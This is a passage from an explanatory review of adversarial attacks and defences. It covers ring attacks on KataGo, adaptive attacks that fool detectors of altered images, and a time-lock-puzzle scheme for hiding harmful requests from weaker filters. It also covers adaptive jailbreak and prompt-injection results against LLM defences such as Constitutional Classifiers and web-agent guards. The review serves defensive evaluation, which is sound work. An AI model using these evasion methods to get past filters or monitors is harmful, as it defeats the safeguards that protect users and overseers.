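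Tseng and colleagues tested this by training a Go program that uses a transformer, the type of network behind language models. A transformer can relate distant parts of the board directly. The program reached roughly the level of the best human players and won two of three games against professionals. But at 65,536 visits, it lost 78% of games to an adversary trained against it. Even the original adversary, which had never played against it, won 2.5% of games at 512 visits.

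Convolutional networks are therefore not the cause, or at least not the only one. A much deeper transformer might do better, but this one misjudged a ring even on an 11-by-11 board, where a network has to relate points over shorter distances. Tseng and colleagues suspect self-play, because a program that plays only against itself may settle into a way of judging groups that its opponent never challenges.

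The design of the network may still matter. *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (Ju, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes a network that combines convolutional and transformer layers. The researchers had the original adversary play against this network and a purely convolutional one from 24 openings in which a ring was already on the board. The attack succeeded in 70% of games against the convolutional network and 24% against the mixed one. But they didn't train a new adversary against the mixed network, so the comparison amounts to testing on a fixed test set.

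Their networks had learned from a million games between strong human players, not from self-play. The convolutional one was still vulnerable, so self-play is probably not the whole explanation. Rings of this size may be rare in normal games, whether people or programs play them. But these networks were much weaker than the latest versions of KataGo, so they may have lost some games for other reasons.

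### Many versions of one attack

The table lists the main results from Tseng and colleagues, including two that they took from Wang and colleagues. The last column gives the computation used to train each adversary, including any earlier adversary it started from, as a percentage of the computation used to train the victim.

| Victim | Adversary | Victim's visits per move | Adversary's win rate | Attack compute |
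|---|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, June 2022 (unpatched) | Original ring attack | 4,096 | 97% | 10% |
| KataGo, May 2023 | Retrained ring attack | 4,096 | 47% | 13% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Gift attack | 512 | 91% | 6% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | New ring attack | 4,096 / 65,536 | 65% / 27% | 13% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Larger ring | 4,096 / 65,536 | 75% / 56% | 9% |
| KataGo after nine rounds | Ninth adversary | 4,096 / 65,536 | 59% / 42% | 26% |
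| KataGo after nine rounds | Fresh adversary | 512 / 4,096 | 81% / 4% | 5% |
| Transformer | Retrained ring attack | 65,536 | 78% | 467% |

The transformer's figure is so high because it had little training by KataGo's standards, and because most of the attack's compute went into training the original adversary. Adapting the attack to the transformer took 409 GPU-days, while training the transformer took 563.

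Every attack in the table except the gift attack uses a ring. The ring attacks differ in the ring's size and position, and especially in the group inside it. The inner group was very large in the second round and close to the smallest possible in the last. In the seventh and eighth rounds, it contained spots where the players can take turns capturing a single stone. The fresh adversary got the victim to connect its ring with normally strong joints, then threatened to cut one.

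The differences between rings hardly matter to human players, who can nearly always escape by capturing the inner group before they lose the ring. The victim programs seem to have learned much more about the particular rings they met than about rings in general, so KataGo appears to need many separate patches where a person would need only one. Ten yes-or-no differences between rings would give 1,024 combinations, and nine rounds of training can sample only a few of them.

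### Who pays for finding the attacks

The nine repairs took 282 GPU-days altogether, while training the nine adversaries took 5,114, about 18 times as much. Because defending against a known attack takes so little compute, Tseng and colleagues think that training on a large enough collection of attacks might make a Go program fully robust. They recommend looking for faster ways to find varied attacks.

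However, the 18-fold difference helps the defender only if someone else finds the attacks, as when Tseng and colleagues told Wu about theirs. Developers who want to fix weaknesses before anyone exploits them also need compute to find them. The nine repairs and the eight new adversaries they required took about 4,400 GPU-days, whereas the fresh adversary took about 1,400 and needed to find only one weakness, though that weakness was of little use against a victim that searched deeply.

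The repairs increased the compute needed for attacks. The original adversary needed about 2,200 GPU-days to win 97% of games at 4,096 visits. The ninth adversary had used more than 7,300 by the end and won 59%. The ring attack on the December 2023 network almost always produced the same shape inside the ring, which may mean that fewer shapes still worked. But attackers can build on earlier attacks. Adapting an old adversary to the May 2024 network took 293 GPU-days, less than 1% of the compute used to train that network.

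A victim can also defend itself by searching more, which generally lowered adversaries' win rates. Against the strongest ring attacks, though, extra search helped less than it would have against a copy of the victim with a fixed search budget.

No adversary won with a ring or a gift on a board smaller than 11 by 11, although more training on small boards might have changed that. Wu considers 8-by-8 Go tentatively solved, meaning that KataGo finds most of the best opening lines. A program that plays almost perfectly has few mistakes left to exploit, but nobody expects such play on a full-size board soon.

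### KataGo in 2025 and 2026

KataGo has continued to improve. Its training website announced strong new networks in March and April 2026. *Transformers are here*, an announcement from the Go analysis service AI Sensei, reports that KataGo has since released a transformer network that misreads fewer complicated fights. Neither source gives results against adversaries, and a stronger program isn't necessarily more robust. Tseng and colleagues' transformer became more vulnerable to the original adversary as it became stronger in training.

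In July 2026, Shin Jinseo, the world's top player, beat KataGo two games to one with a two-stone handicap, worth about 18 points. The following month, Lantz, in *Go Lives*, asked the Go teacher Nate Morse whether the ring trick had contributed to the win. Morse said it hadn't, and that the trick no longer works because KataGo has trained on those positions. Morse also believes that KataGo has many other weaknesses, most of them harder for people to understand, and that each would last only until KataGo had trained on it.

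The problem with rings may not be entirely solved, however. Go Magic's *David Wu on Building KataGo, the Limits of Go AI*, an article based on an interview with Wu, lists circular groups among Go programs' remaining weaknesses. Both accounts could be right if KataGo now handles familiar rings but not some unusual ones.

The only way to find out whether a current network can still be beaten is to train a new adversary against it, and the May 2024 version seems to be the last one for which anyone has published such a test. The failure of the old attack isn't much evidence either way, because it had already stopped working by May 2023, when a retrained adversary still won almost half its games.

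## Why a rejector can be fooled together with the model it guards

A Go program has to respond to every position, but an image classifier or a language model can decline to answer. Developers who can't get a model to handle altered pictures correctly may still hope to detect them, and they can often add a rejector to do this without retraining the model. But a rejector that learns from examples also has a worst case, and an attacker can search for an input that fools both the rejector and the model.

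### One search against two models

Let f be the main model and r the rejector, with r(x̃) = 1 when the rejector refuses an input and 0 when it accepts. For an original input x with correct answer y, the attacker now has to

find x̃ in C(x) such that f(x̃) ≠ y and r(x̃) = 0

Any input that fools both the model and the rejector would also have fooled the model on its own. A separate rejector therefore never gives the attacker new ways to get a wrong answer, and it usually removes some existing ones. Its value depends on how many remain and how hard they are to find.

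Attacks such as PGD search with a single loss. Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, added a second loss for the rejector and minimised

‖x̃ − x‖² + c × [ℓ_f(x̃) + ℓ_r(x̃)]

The first term keeps the change to the picture small. The loss ℓ_f is low when the model gives the wrong answer the attacker wants, ℓ_r is low when the rejector accepts the picture, and c sets how heavily the two losses are weighted relative to the size of the change.

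For some rejectors, they instead merged the rejector and the model it guards into one classifier with an extra label, "attack". The score of this label is the highest ordinary score multiplied by one plus the rejector's score, which is positive when the rejector refuses the input. If the highest ordinary score is 10, a rejector score of 0.2 gives "attack" the top score, 12, while a rejector score of −0.2 gives it only 8. An attacker can then run a standard attack on the merged classifier. If the merged classifier labels the resulting input "truck", the original model also labels it "truck" and the rejector accepts it.

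### Ten detectors of altered images

Carlini and Wagner tested ten detectors from seven recent papers, using MNIST digits and CIFAR-10 photographs. They measured how much an attack had to change a picture by the straight-line distance between its old and new pixel values. Without a detector, the average distance for digits was 2.05.

| What the detector used | Attack that ignored the detector | Attack that took it into account |
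|---|---|---|
| An extra "attack" label in the classifier | Caught 98.5% on digits | Always worked, with 10% more change |
| A separate network trained to spot attacks | Caught 98% on digits | Always worked, with slightly over 10% more change |
| A network reading the classifier's inner layers | Caught 81% on photographs, but refused 28% of ordinary ones | Worked, with 34% more change, still invisible |
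| Patterns of pixels that hardly vary in ordinary pictures | Worked on digits, not on photographs | Worked by leaving those patterns alone |
| Only the main patterns in a picture, ignoring the rest | No separate result | Needed less change than against an ordinary convolutional network |
| Statistical patterns in the inner layers | First stage caught 62% on digits, but refused 37% of ordinary ones | Not needed |
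| A statistical comparison of whole sets of pictures | Found no difference, even with 10,000 photographs | Not needed |
| Closeness to training pictures in an inner layer | Worked on digits, not on photographs | Worked on digits, with 86% more change, which people begin to notice |
| Agreement between runs with random parts of the network switched off | Caught 75% on digits and 95% on photographs | Worked 98% of the time, with 80% more change on digits and about five times as much on photographs |
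| Blurring the picture before classifying it | Corrected 80% of weak attacks on digits | Worked, with no extra change |

Several detectors relied on quirks of the dataset or of particular attacks. In MNIST, the digits sit in the middle of the picture and the pixels around the edge are nearly always black. Typical attacks brighten those pixels slightly, so a detector can catch them by checking the edge, but an attacker can leave the edge unchanged. The detector that used the model's inner layers caught 99% of two simple kinds of attack. It did much worse against a stronger attack, even though that attack was not designed to evade it.

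The detector that switched off random parts of the network held up best, and Carlini and Wagner consider it the only one they didn't break completely. It still caught 60% of the altered pictures in their first joint attack, because its score varied so widely that no value of c balanced it against the other terms. They then made several fixed copies of the network, each with different parts switched off, and searched for a picture that all the copies would mislabel in the same way. This raised the attack's success rate to 98%. If they had stopped after the first attempt, the detector would have looked much stronger than it was.

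Keeping a detector secret doesn't help much either. Carlini and Wagner trained their own copy of the classifier with the extra label, using different pictures, and attacked the copy. The altered pictures fooled the original 98% of the time and required 4% more change than the same kind of attack on an undefended classifier.

### Detecting attacks is nearly as hard as classifying them

Carlini and Wagner had to devise a new attack for nearly every detector. Tramèr (2021), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, gives a way to spot doubtful claims about detectors without attacking them. The method turns a good detector into a good classifier that never rejects an input.

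Here a detector is a classifier that can also refuse. It is robust at distance ε around a picture x if it labels x correctly and, for every picture within ε of x, either gives the correct label or refuses. Tramèr builds a classifier from it that handles a possibly altered picture x̂ as follows:

1. Run the detector on x̂. If it accepts, give its label.
2. If it refuses, search all pictures within ε/2 of x̂ for one that it accepts, and give the label of that picture.
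3. If there is no such picture, guess.

This classifier is robust at distance ε/2 wherever the detector is robust at distance ε. Suppose an attacker has moved x by at most ε/2 to get x̂. If the detector accepts x̂, its label is correct, because x̂ is within ε of x. If the detector refuses x̂, the search in step 2 will succeed, because x is within ε/2 of x̂ and the detector accepts x. Any picture x′ the search finds is within ε/2 of x̂, and therefore within ε of x. Since the detector accepts x′, it must label it correctly. The same reasoning explains why a code that can detect a certain number of errors in a message can correct half as many.

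Step 2 could take impossibly long for a real network, so this classifier is impractical. But it needs no more training data than the detector did. Tramèr argues that a lack of data limits classifiers' robustness more than a lack of computation does, and that nobody knows how to gain much robustness by spending longer on each picture. If a detector's claimed results imply a slow classifier far better than any known one, either its designers have unknowingly made a breakthrough or the claim is wrong.

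Tramèr applied this test to 14 published detectors, and for 12 of them the claims implied classifiers far more robust than the best at the time. One CIFAR-10 detector's claimed 75% accuracy against changes of size 2.9 implies a classifier with 75% accuracy at size 1.45, where the best known classifier managed 30%. Another detector's results imply a classifier with 81% accuracy when an attacker can change each pixel by up to 10 levels. That would still be a record in 2026, since the leading network on RobustBench does worse even with a limit of 8 levels. Most of the designers had tested only against fixed attacks. In one case, the permitted change was larger than the average distance from a digit to the nearest picture of a different digit, so an attacker could have replaced a 3 with a real 8.

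Tramèr also proved the reverse, that a classifier robust at ε/2 can be turned into a detector robust at ε, though the detector may be slow. The detector refuses any picture if the classifier labels another picture within ε/2 differently. Results for certified defences, which come with a mathematical proof for each picture, closely match this. The best certified classifier had 39% accuracy against changes of 4 levels, and a certified detector had 37% against changes of 8 levels.

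A refusal option therefore roughly doubles the distance the defence can cover, which is useful but much less than many designers had claimed. The argument requires a distance measure under which going from x to x′ through x̂ is never shorter than going directly. It doesn't cover attacks that paste a sticker over part of a picture, for instance, and it is of little use for jailbreaks, which needn't stay close to any harmless prompt.

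### Detectors of unfamiliar inputs

Another type of rejector learns what normal inputs look like and refuses anything unfamiliar. It seems well suited to out-of-distribution attacks because it doesn't need examples of them. Azizmalayeri, Soltani Moakhar and colleagues (2022) tested many such detectors in *Your Out-of-Distribution Detection Method is Not Robust!* The familiar pictures came from CIFAR-10 and the unfamiliar ones from eight other collections, including digits, birds and flowers. The attacker targeted the detector itself and could change each pixel by up to 8 levels.

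They scored each detector by its AUROC, the probability that it rates a random unfamiliar picture as more unusual than a random familiar one. A perfect detector scores 1, and random guessing scores 0.5.

| Detector | No attack | Unfamiliar pictures altered | Both kinds altered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best without an attack | 0.995 | 0.495 | 0.000 |
| Best of the existing methods under attack | 0.821 | 0.648 | 0.415 |
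| New detector by Azizmalayeri and colleagues | 0.943 | 0.862 | 0.693 |

Every existing method did worse than chance when the attacker altered familiar pictures to look strange and strange pictures to look familiar. Someone trying to get an input past a rejector only needs to make strange pictures look familiar, and some existing methods did slightly better than chance against that alone.

The new detector did much better because Azizmalayeri and colleagues adversarially trained the detector itself on altered pictures of both kinds. They also trained it on artificial examples from a generator that learns to imitate familiar pictures. So patching a rejector can work to some extent, as it does for classifiers, but the evidence comes mainly from one kind of attack, run by the detector's own designers.

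They also showed how much the attacker's target matters. The designers of one earlier defence had tested its detector only with attacks on the classifier. The detector scored 0.813 under such attacks, but only 0.544 when the attack targeted the detector.

Many detectors do badly even when the attacker ignores them. Lorenz, Fernandez and colleagues (2024), in *Deciphering the Definition of Adversarial Robustness for Post-hoc OOD Detectors*, tested 16 detectors that can be added to a finished classifier, using attacks aimed only at the classifier, and judged all 16 inadequate. On a standard network for large photographs, nine scored below 0.01 against PGD, an attack that takes many small steps. These nine almost always rated an attacked picture as more normal than an untouched one. This is probably because PGD keeps altering the picture after the label has changed, until the network is very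 confident in the wrong answer, and many detectors treat confidence as a sign of normality.

If such a detector is reversed to refuse pictures on which the network is unusually confident, an attacker can stop the attack before confidence rises that high. Against DeepFool, an attack that looks for the smallest change that flips the label, all 16 detectors scored between 0.49 and 0.66. Two detectors based on the Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far an input is from the average of a class while allowing for normal variation, scored 0.95 and nearly 1 against PGD but only 0.65 and 0.49 against DeepFool.

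### What it costs to add more rejectors

Each rejector that developers add to catch a new attack also refuses some harmless inputs, and these refusals add up. Suppose a company runs 20 rejectors that each refuse 0.1% of harmless inputs, and their mistakes are independent. A harmless input gets through all of them with probability 0.999²⁰, or about 98%, so together they refuse about 2%. With 100 rejectors the figure is 9.5%, and with 693 it is half. If the rejectors tend to make the same mistakes, the total is lower. One of the ten detectors that Carlini and Wagner tested was a chain of this kind, which refused a picture if any stage flagged it. When they trained it to catch a strong attack, it refused 92% of ordinary digits and 98% of ordinary photographs.

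The benefits of adding rejectors don't multiply in the same way. If 20 rejectors each missed half of all attacks independently, only about one attack in a million would get past them all. But an adaptive attacker adds a loss for each rejector to the search and looks for an input that all 20 accept, so the misses are no longer independent. More rejectors may still make the search harder, but you can't calculate how much harder from their separate catch rates.

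Attacks are also usually rare, which makes false positives more important. Suppose a service receives 10 million messages a day, of which 100 are attacks, and its 20 rejectors together catch 95 of them. They also refuse about 200,000 harmless messages, so only about one refusal in 2,100 stops an attack. Even with a combined false positive rate of 0.1%, they would refuse about 10,000 harmless messages, and only about one refusal in 106 would stop an attack. The company might accept this if a refusal only delays the user by a few seconds and an attack could do serious damage. But it can't reasonably ban people because of a single refusal, or have staff investigate each one.

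### Guarantees for classifiers that may refuse

Under some conditions, a classifier that can refuse inputs has a guarantee against inputs of any kind, not just small changes to familiar ones. Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues (2020) proved this in *Beyond Perturbations* for a method they call Rejectron, which uses a whole batch of unlabeled test inputs to select which ones to refuse. The guarantee holds even if the attacker knows everything about the classifier and the method and can replace any part of the batch.

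Rejectron first trains an ordinary classifier h. It then looks for another classifier of the same type that agrees with h on all the training examples but disagrees with it on many test inputs. If it finds one, it refuses every input on which the two disagree and searches again. It stops when no such classifier disagrees with h on more than a fraction ε of the test inputs, counting only disagreements on inputs it hasn't yet refused.

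This works if the true labelling rule is one of the classifiers that the search considers. The true rule agrees with h on the training examples, because h labels all of those correctly, and disagrees with h wherever h is wrong. If the accepted inputs that h mislabels made up more than a fraction ε of the batch, the true rule would be a suitable classifier for the search to find, so Rejectron wouldn't have stopped. Once it stops, those errors make up at most a fraction ε of the batch. Rejectron also never refuses a training example, so it is unlikely to refuse many new inputs from the same source.

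With n training examples and n test inputs, there is a value of ε that limits both the errors and the refusals of unmodified inputs, with probability at least 1 − δ:

ε = √(2d × log₂(2n) / n) + log₂(1/δ) / n

Here d is the VC dimension, which measures how flexible a type of classifier is. It is the largest number of inputs that classifiers of that type can label in every possible way. For d = 10 and n = 1,000,000, ε is about 2%. The bound shrinks only with the square root of n, so halving it takes roughly four times as much data. Goldwasser and colleagues also proved that no method can do much better in general.

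The guarantee has several conditions:

- The test inputs arrive in large batches, or the system can wait before acting on them.
- The correct label for a given input doesn't change between training and use.
- The true rule, or something very close to it, is among the classifiers considered.
- The training method finds the best classifier of its type, which nobody can ensure for large neural networks. Their VC dimension is also so large that the bound usually says nothing.

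Even when all this holds, an error rate of 2% in a batch of a million allows 20,000 errors. The guarantee suits defenders who want to stop an attacker from repeatedly using the same trick, as spammers do, but it helps little when a single success is enough. Goldwasser and colleagues demonstrated the difference with handwritten letters. Their attacker found one misclassified example of each letter and submitted thousands of almost identical copies. A standard classifier with a refusal option, which processed each picture separately, got these copies wrong. A simple version of their method detected that the batch contained far too many similar pictures and refused most of them.

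An attacker may also want to cause refusals. Chen, Raghuram and colleagues (2023), in *Stratified Adversarial Robustness with Rejection*, give the example of a self-driving car that refuses to read a slightly altered speed-limit sign and needs a person to take over. They examined a detector for digits that refused only 1.82% of ordinary pictures and did well on the usual tests, which count refusing an altered picture as a success. But an attacker could make it refuse 99.3% of the test pictures by changing each pixel by no more than 2% of its range.

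To fix this, Chen and colleagues count refusals of slightly altered pictures as errors, and penalise refusals less as the change grows. Their detector resembles Tramèr's reverse construction. It starts from an adversarially trained classifier, uses PGD to look for a nearby picture that gets a different label, and refuses if it finds one. Suppose the classifier labels every original picture correctly, and each is at least three quarters of ε away from the nearest picture with a different label. Chen and colleagues prove that such a detector can correctly label every picture changed by up to ε/2, and either correctly label or refuse every picture changed by up to ε. The original classifier may mislabel pictures changed by between three quarters of ε and ε.

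In tests with adaptive attacks on CIFAR-10, the detector's total loss from errors and refusals was at least 7.3% lower than that of earlier methods. The detector was set to refuse about 5% of the ordinary photographs that the classifier would have labelled correctly. The improvement depends on already having a fairly robust classifier.

### Filters weaker than the model

Companies usually want a language model's filter to be much cheaper to run than the model itself. In *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) argue that attackers can exploit this difference and that no amount of training can prevent it. They prove that for some models, an attacker can easily write harmful prompts that no filter much faster than the model can distinguish from innocent ones.

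The proof uses a time-lock puzzle, which is quick to make but slow to solve. The standard puzzle is to start with a number r and square it t times, keeping only the remainder after division by n, where n is the product of two large secret primes. Cryptographers believe that anyone who doesn't know the primes has to do the t squarings one after another, even with many computers. The person who made the puzzle knows the primes and can take a shortcut, which might need only a few thousand multiplications when t is a billion.

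The attack goes as follows:

1. The attacker makes a puzzle and encrypts a harmful request, using the solution as the key. The puzzle and the encrypted request together look like random bits.
2. The attacker generates an innocent text with a small language model. Such a model normally picks each word with the help of random numbers, and the attacker uses the bits from step 1 instead. The text therefore looks just like any other text from the small model.
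3. The main model works backwards from the words to the bits, solves the puzzle, decrypts the request and carries it out.

A filter that has much less time than the main model can't solve the puzzle, even if its designers know exactly how the attack works. It has to either let the harmful prompts through or refuse harmless ones about as often as it refuses harmful ones.

The proof assumes that time-lock puzzles exist, that the filter is significantly faster than the model, and that innocent prompts are varied enough to hide the bits. It also requires a model that decodes hidden messages in this way. Ball and colleagues designed a theoretical one for the proof, and they acknowledge that its behaviour is contrived. They showed that a filter much faster than the model can't protect every possible model, which leaves open whether it can protect the models people use. A much simpler version of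 the problem is realistic, though. If a large model can read a cipher that a small filter can't, an attacker can write the request in that cipher.

If the model and the attacker share a secret key, Ball and colleagues can prove their result from a weaker assumption, and it then covers any filter that runs in a practical amount of time. They prove a similar result for filters that check the model's answers, including filters with more computing power than the model, but only for answers whose harm is very hard to recognise. They point out that a filter for answers is easy to build when the harm is easy to recognise, so the result doesn't rule out catching a plainly written recipe for a weapon.

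These proofs apply only to filters that don't use the model's internal activity. A rejector that reads this activity could look for the harmful request after the model has decoded it, and would take less compute than running a second model of the same size. It would still have to withstand a joint attack, which the image detector that read the classifier's inner layers failed to do.

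## How repaired language models fared against attackers who adapt

When developers report that a repaired language model resists 98% of attacks, they have often tested it on a fixed set of known attacks. The score is weak evidence of how the model will fare against the next attacker, who will notice that those attacks fail and try something else.

### What a fixed test set leaves out

An attack usually gets onto the list of known attacks because it worked on an earlier model. Nobody has tuned it to the new defence, and the developers may have trained on the list itself or on similar attacks. A low attack success rate may then mean only that the model has learned to resist the attacks on the list.

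The score is also an average, but an attacker may need only one success. Suppose a defence lets through 1% of the attacks on a list, and an attacker can keep producing new ones that each have the same 1% chance. If the tries are independent, the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 63%, after 100 tries, and 95% after 300. Real tries aren't independent, and if the 1% all involve the same few requests, more tries at other requests won't help. But the attacker in this example learns nothing from failure, whereas an adaptive attacker varies the attempts that came closest and may need far fewer than 300 tries.

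*A red-team study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 models* (2026) covers four families of automated attack and 7,826 harmful requests, and a panel of three judge models checked every apparent success. Fixed ways of disguising a request had almost stopped working. Most of the remaining successes came from attacks that revise their prompts over repeated tries. A fixed test set of disguised requests would have suggested that the repair was nearly complete.

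### An early case: the injury classifier

Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, found the same gap in 2022. In *Adversarial Training for High-Stakes Reliability*, Ziegler, Nix and colleagues had a language model continue short stories and trained a classifier to reject any continuation in which someone gets hurt. On ordinary stories, the first version of the classifier reduced the share of continuations with an injury from about 2.4% to 0.003%, which was close to the smallest rate they could measure.

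Contractors needed only about 20 minutes to find an injury that the classifier missed, or 13 with a software tool that helped them rewrite stories. After adversarial training on such failures, they needed 44 minutes without the tool and 26 with it, which is about twice as long but still less than an hour. Performance on ordinary stories stayed about the same, so a test on those stories would not have revealed the improvement.

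### Twelve defences and four kinds of search

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, October 2025) is the broadest comparison of fixed and adaptive testing. Researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and several other organisations attacked 12 defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection, for most of which the original papers gave attack success rates near zero.

The researchers searched for successful attacks in four ways. One followed the model's gradients, as attacks on image classifiers do. Another used reinforcement learning, which rewarded an attacking language model for getting closer to a successful attack. In a third, a language model repeatedly rewrote the most promising attempts. The fourth was a competition with $20,000 in prizes, in which more than 500 people tried to beat the defences by hand. For each defence, the researchers chose the methods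 they thought most likely to work.

| Defence | How it works | Success rate of adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Marks the text the model should trust | Over 95%, up from as little as 1% on fixed attacks |
| Prompt Sandwiching | Repeats the user's request after untrusted text | Over 95%, up from as little as 1% on fixed attacks |
| RPO | Adds a protective prompt, tuned on known attacks | 98% |
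| MetaSecAlign | Retrains the model against prompt injection | 96%, up from 2% on fixed attacks |
| StruQ | Retrains the model against prompt injection | Every case tested |
| Circuit Breakers | Retrains the model against jailbreaks | 100% |
| Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | Filters | Over 90% for each |
| PIGuard | Filter | 71% |
| MELON | Compares two runs of the model to spot injected commands | 76%, or 95% if the attacker knew the defence |
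| Data Sentinel | Checks whether the input disrupts a secret test task | Every case tested |

MetaSecAlign gives the cleanest comparison because the main difference between its 2% and 96% figures is the attacker. Both come from the same benchmark, which simulates an assistant that uses tools such as email and calendars. All three retrained models had learned from attacks that their designers generated with a mix of simple rules and optimisation. Nasr and colleagues compare this with the early history of image classifiers, where training on precomputed or weak attacks failed as soon as attackers adapted. Only min-max training continued to work, and only against the kinds of attack included in its search.

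The filters did a little better. The automated search failed against PIGuard in 29% of cases, even though it received the filter's confidence score after every attempt, which an outside attacker often wouldn't have. People without access to the scores also got past the filters, with 123 successful injections even under the strictest setting. Many of the texts that got through didn't look harmful or openly contradict the user, so a filter strict enough to catch them would also refuse a lot of ordinary text. Combining several filters didn't stop the attacks either, though the researchers still consider filters useful against unskilled or opportunistic attackers.

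Knowing how the MELON defence worked raised the attack's success rate by 19 percentage points, but the attack already succeeded three times out of four without that knowledge.

On a selected set of cases that both people and the automated search attempted, the search succeeded in 69% and people in 100%. A developer who relied on the search alone would have concluded that nearly a third of these cases were secure. The figure for people counts a case as beaten if anyone in the competition beat it, so it doesn't show that a typical participant is better than the search. But it matters more for a public service, because one person who finds a jailbreak can share it with others.

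Adaptive tests can also exaggerate an attacker's success. Against StruQ, reinforcement learning produced attacks that scored highly without defeating the defence. The researchers therefore checked all the successful attacks by hand. They also warn against ranking the defences by these numbers, since they did not test them all on the same tasks.

Nasr and colleagues designed the experiment to test whether each defence could be beaten, and it provides much less evidence about how much beating one would cost. They gave the attacker plenty of computing power and hold that a defence isn't robust if any adaptive attack defeats it. That standard makes sense for a defence that has to work every time, but a spam filter only has to make attacks unprofitable.

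### Deceptive pop-ups and web agents

A web agent is a language model that operates a browser for its user. In November 2026, Zhang, Zhong and colleagues tested defences for these agents in *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection*. They attacked the agents with pop-ups that looked like routine notices but led to something harmful, such as a fake sign-in page, and counted an attack as successful only if the agent completed the harmful action. One of the two agents saw only screenshots, and the other also received a list of the page's buttons and links. The adaptive attacker had up to ten tries at each page and received feedback from the defence.

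Averaged over all the defences, adaptive attacks succeeded about 92% of the time against both agents. This average is weak evidence that adaptation defeats good defences, because most of the defences had already failed against the fixed attack, which worked at least 87% of the time in 16 of the 21 combinations of defence and agent. The other five combinations are more informative about the effect of adaptation.

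| Defence | Agent | Fixed attack | Adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| SnapGuard | With page elements | 15.9% | 80.6% |
| SnapGuard | Screenshots only | 24.3% | 78.3% |
| In-Context Defense | Screenshots only | 36.9% | 69.8% |
| DeAction | Screenshots only | 60.9% | 88.3% |
| DeAction | With page elements | 70.4% | 74.1% |
| Average of all 11 defences | With page elements | 81% | 92% |
| Average of all 10 defences | Screenshots only | 78% | 92% |

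SnapGuard had the best score on the fixed attack and lost the most when the attacker adapted. Nearly all its alarms came from a check on how visually complex a page was, which has little to do with whether a pop-up is malicious. DeAction, which compares each action with the user's task, lost only 3.7 percentage points with one agent, but it raised an alarm in 43 of 60 of that agent's runs on harmless pages.

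Several of the defences had reduced attack success to almost zero on an older benchmark whose pop-ups state their harmful purpose openly. A different fixed test set was sometimes enough to expose a weakness, without an adaptive attacker.

Zhang and colleagues also tried patching a detector called WARD, which had hardly reduced the success of the fixed attack, by training it further on their attack pages. The success rate dropped from 87% to 0% for one agent and from 91.5% to 0% for the other. But the detector now raised false alarms on 76.7% and 38.9% of similar pop-ups with legitimate notices, compared with 1.1% before. It seems to have learned largely to flag pop-ups. The starting rates are those of the fixed attack, so the comparison also doesn't show how the repaired detector would do against an attacker who adapted again.

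### One filter system and its rebuilds

Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers are the best-documented example of a filter that has gone through several rounds of attack and repair. Sharma, Tong and colleagues described the first version in *Constitutional Classifiers* (January 2025). The "constitution" is a list of plain-language rules about which content to allow and which to block. A language model uses the rules to write training examples of both kinds. Other programs then translate and paraphrase the examples and disguise some with known jailbreaks. One classifier reads the user's prompt. A second scores the answer as the model writes it and can stop it partway through.

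The goal was to prevent universal jailbreaks, since someone who wants help with a weapon probably needs detailed answers to many questions. Anthropic invited 405 people to attack a prototype and offered up to $15,000 for a strategy that answered ten forbidden questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The participants spent an estimated 4,720 hours on it (90% confidence interval 3,242 to 7,417), hence the paper's figure of "over 3,000" hours. Nobody got answers to all ten questions with even half the detail that an unguarded model gives. One apparent success was due to a bug that let users see up to 128 more tokens after the classifier had flagged an answer.

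The prototype refused too many harmless requests for general use. A later version was practical, raising refusals of ordinary traffic by 0.38 percentage points and computing costs by 23.7%. It refused over 95% of jailbreak attempts that the developers had kept out of its training data, compared with 14% for the unguarded model, but this was an automated evaluation on a prepared set of attempts. The thousands of hours of human attacks were on the prototype, while the 0.38-point figure is for the later version, so quoting them together can make the early evidence look stronger than it was.

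Cunningham, Wei and colleagues reported on the rebuilds a year later in *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026). Further testing had shown that neither classifier in the original design checked the whole conversation, so a harmful answer could pass as innocent when classified without the question. The first rebuild replaced both with an "exchange classifier", which checks the answer together with the prompt. It worked better but used 50% more compute.

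To reduce computation, the next system used a small classifier to screen all traffic and passed about 10% of it to a better one. The final system screens with a probe, a very simple classifier that adds almost no computation because it uses the internal activity of the model it guards. The probe passes about 5.5% of traffic to a separate classifier, and the system combines the two scores. The probe and the separate classifier tend to share fewer mistakes than two separate classifiers do, which makes the combination stronger.

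People tried to get all four systems to answer eight forbidden questions. Cunningham and colleagues call an attack a high-risk vulnerability if it gets answers to more than five of them, each with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give.

| System | High-risk vulnerabilities | Queries by attackers | Per 100,000 queries | Attacks that answered all eight | Computing cost (original = 100) | Ordinary traffic refused |
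|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original design | 13 | 695,000 | 1.87 | 4 | 100 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 2 | 226,000 | 0.89 | 1 | 150 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage system | 5 | 569,000 | 0.88 | 0 | 28 | 0.036% |
| Final system | 1 | 198,000 | 0.51 | 0 | 3.5 | 0.050% |

The final system needs about a twenty-ninth of the computing power of the original design and refuses ordinary requests slightly less often. The drop in computing power is probably the most encouraging part of the study for defenders, because it makes it practical to run the system on every conversation.

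Attackers who get past the filter may also get much worse answers from the model. On a test of difficult science questions, two attacks of the kind that beat the original design lowered the model's accuracy from 74.2% to 32.3% and 49%. But the gap between the two suggests that other attacks could reduce accuracy less, and Cunningham and colleagues expect attackers to find such attacks.

### How much the vulnerability counts can show

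The exchange classifier's vulnerability rate was less than half that of the original design, but both rates rest on small counts. To get a rough idea of the uncertainty, we can treat the discoveries as independent events that occur at a constant average rate, so that their number follows a Poisson distribution. If attackers found 13 vulnerabilities, the 95% interval for the expected number runs from 6.9 to 22.2. If they found two, it runs from 0.24 to 7.2. Dividing by the number of queries gives:

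- original design: 1.0 to 3.2 vulnerabilities per 100,000 queries
- exchange classifier: 0.1 to 3.2 vulnerabilities per 100,000 queries

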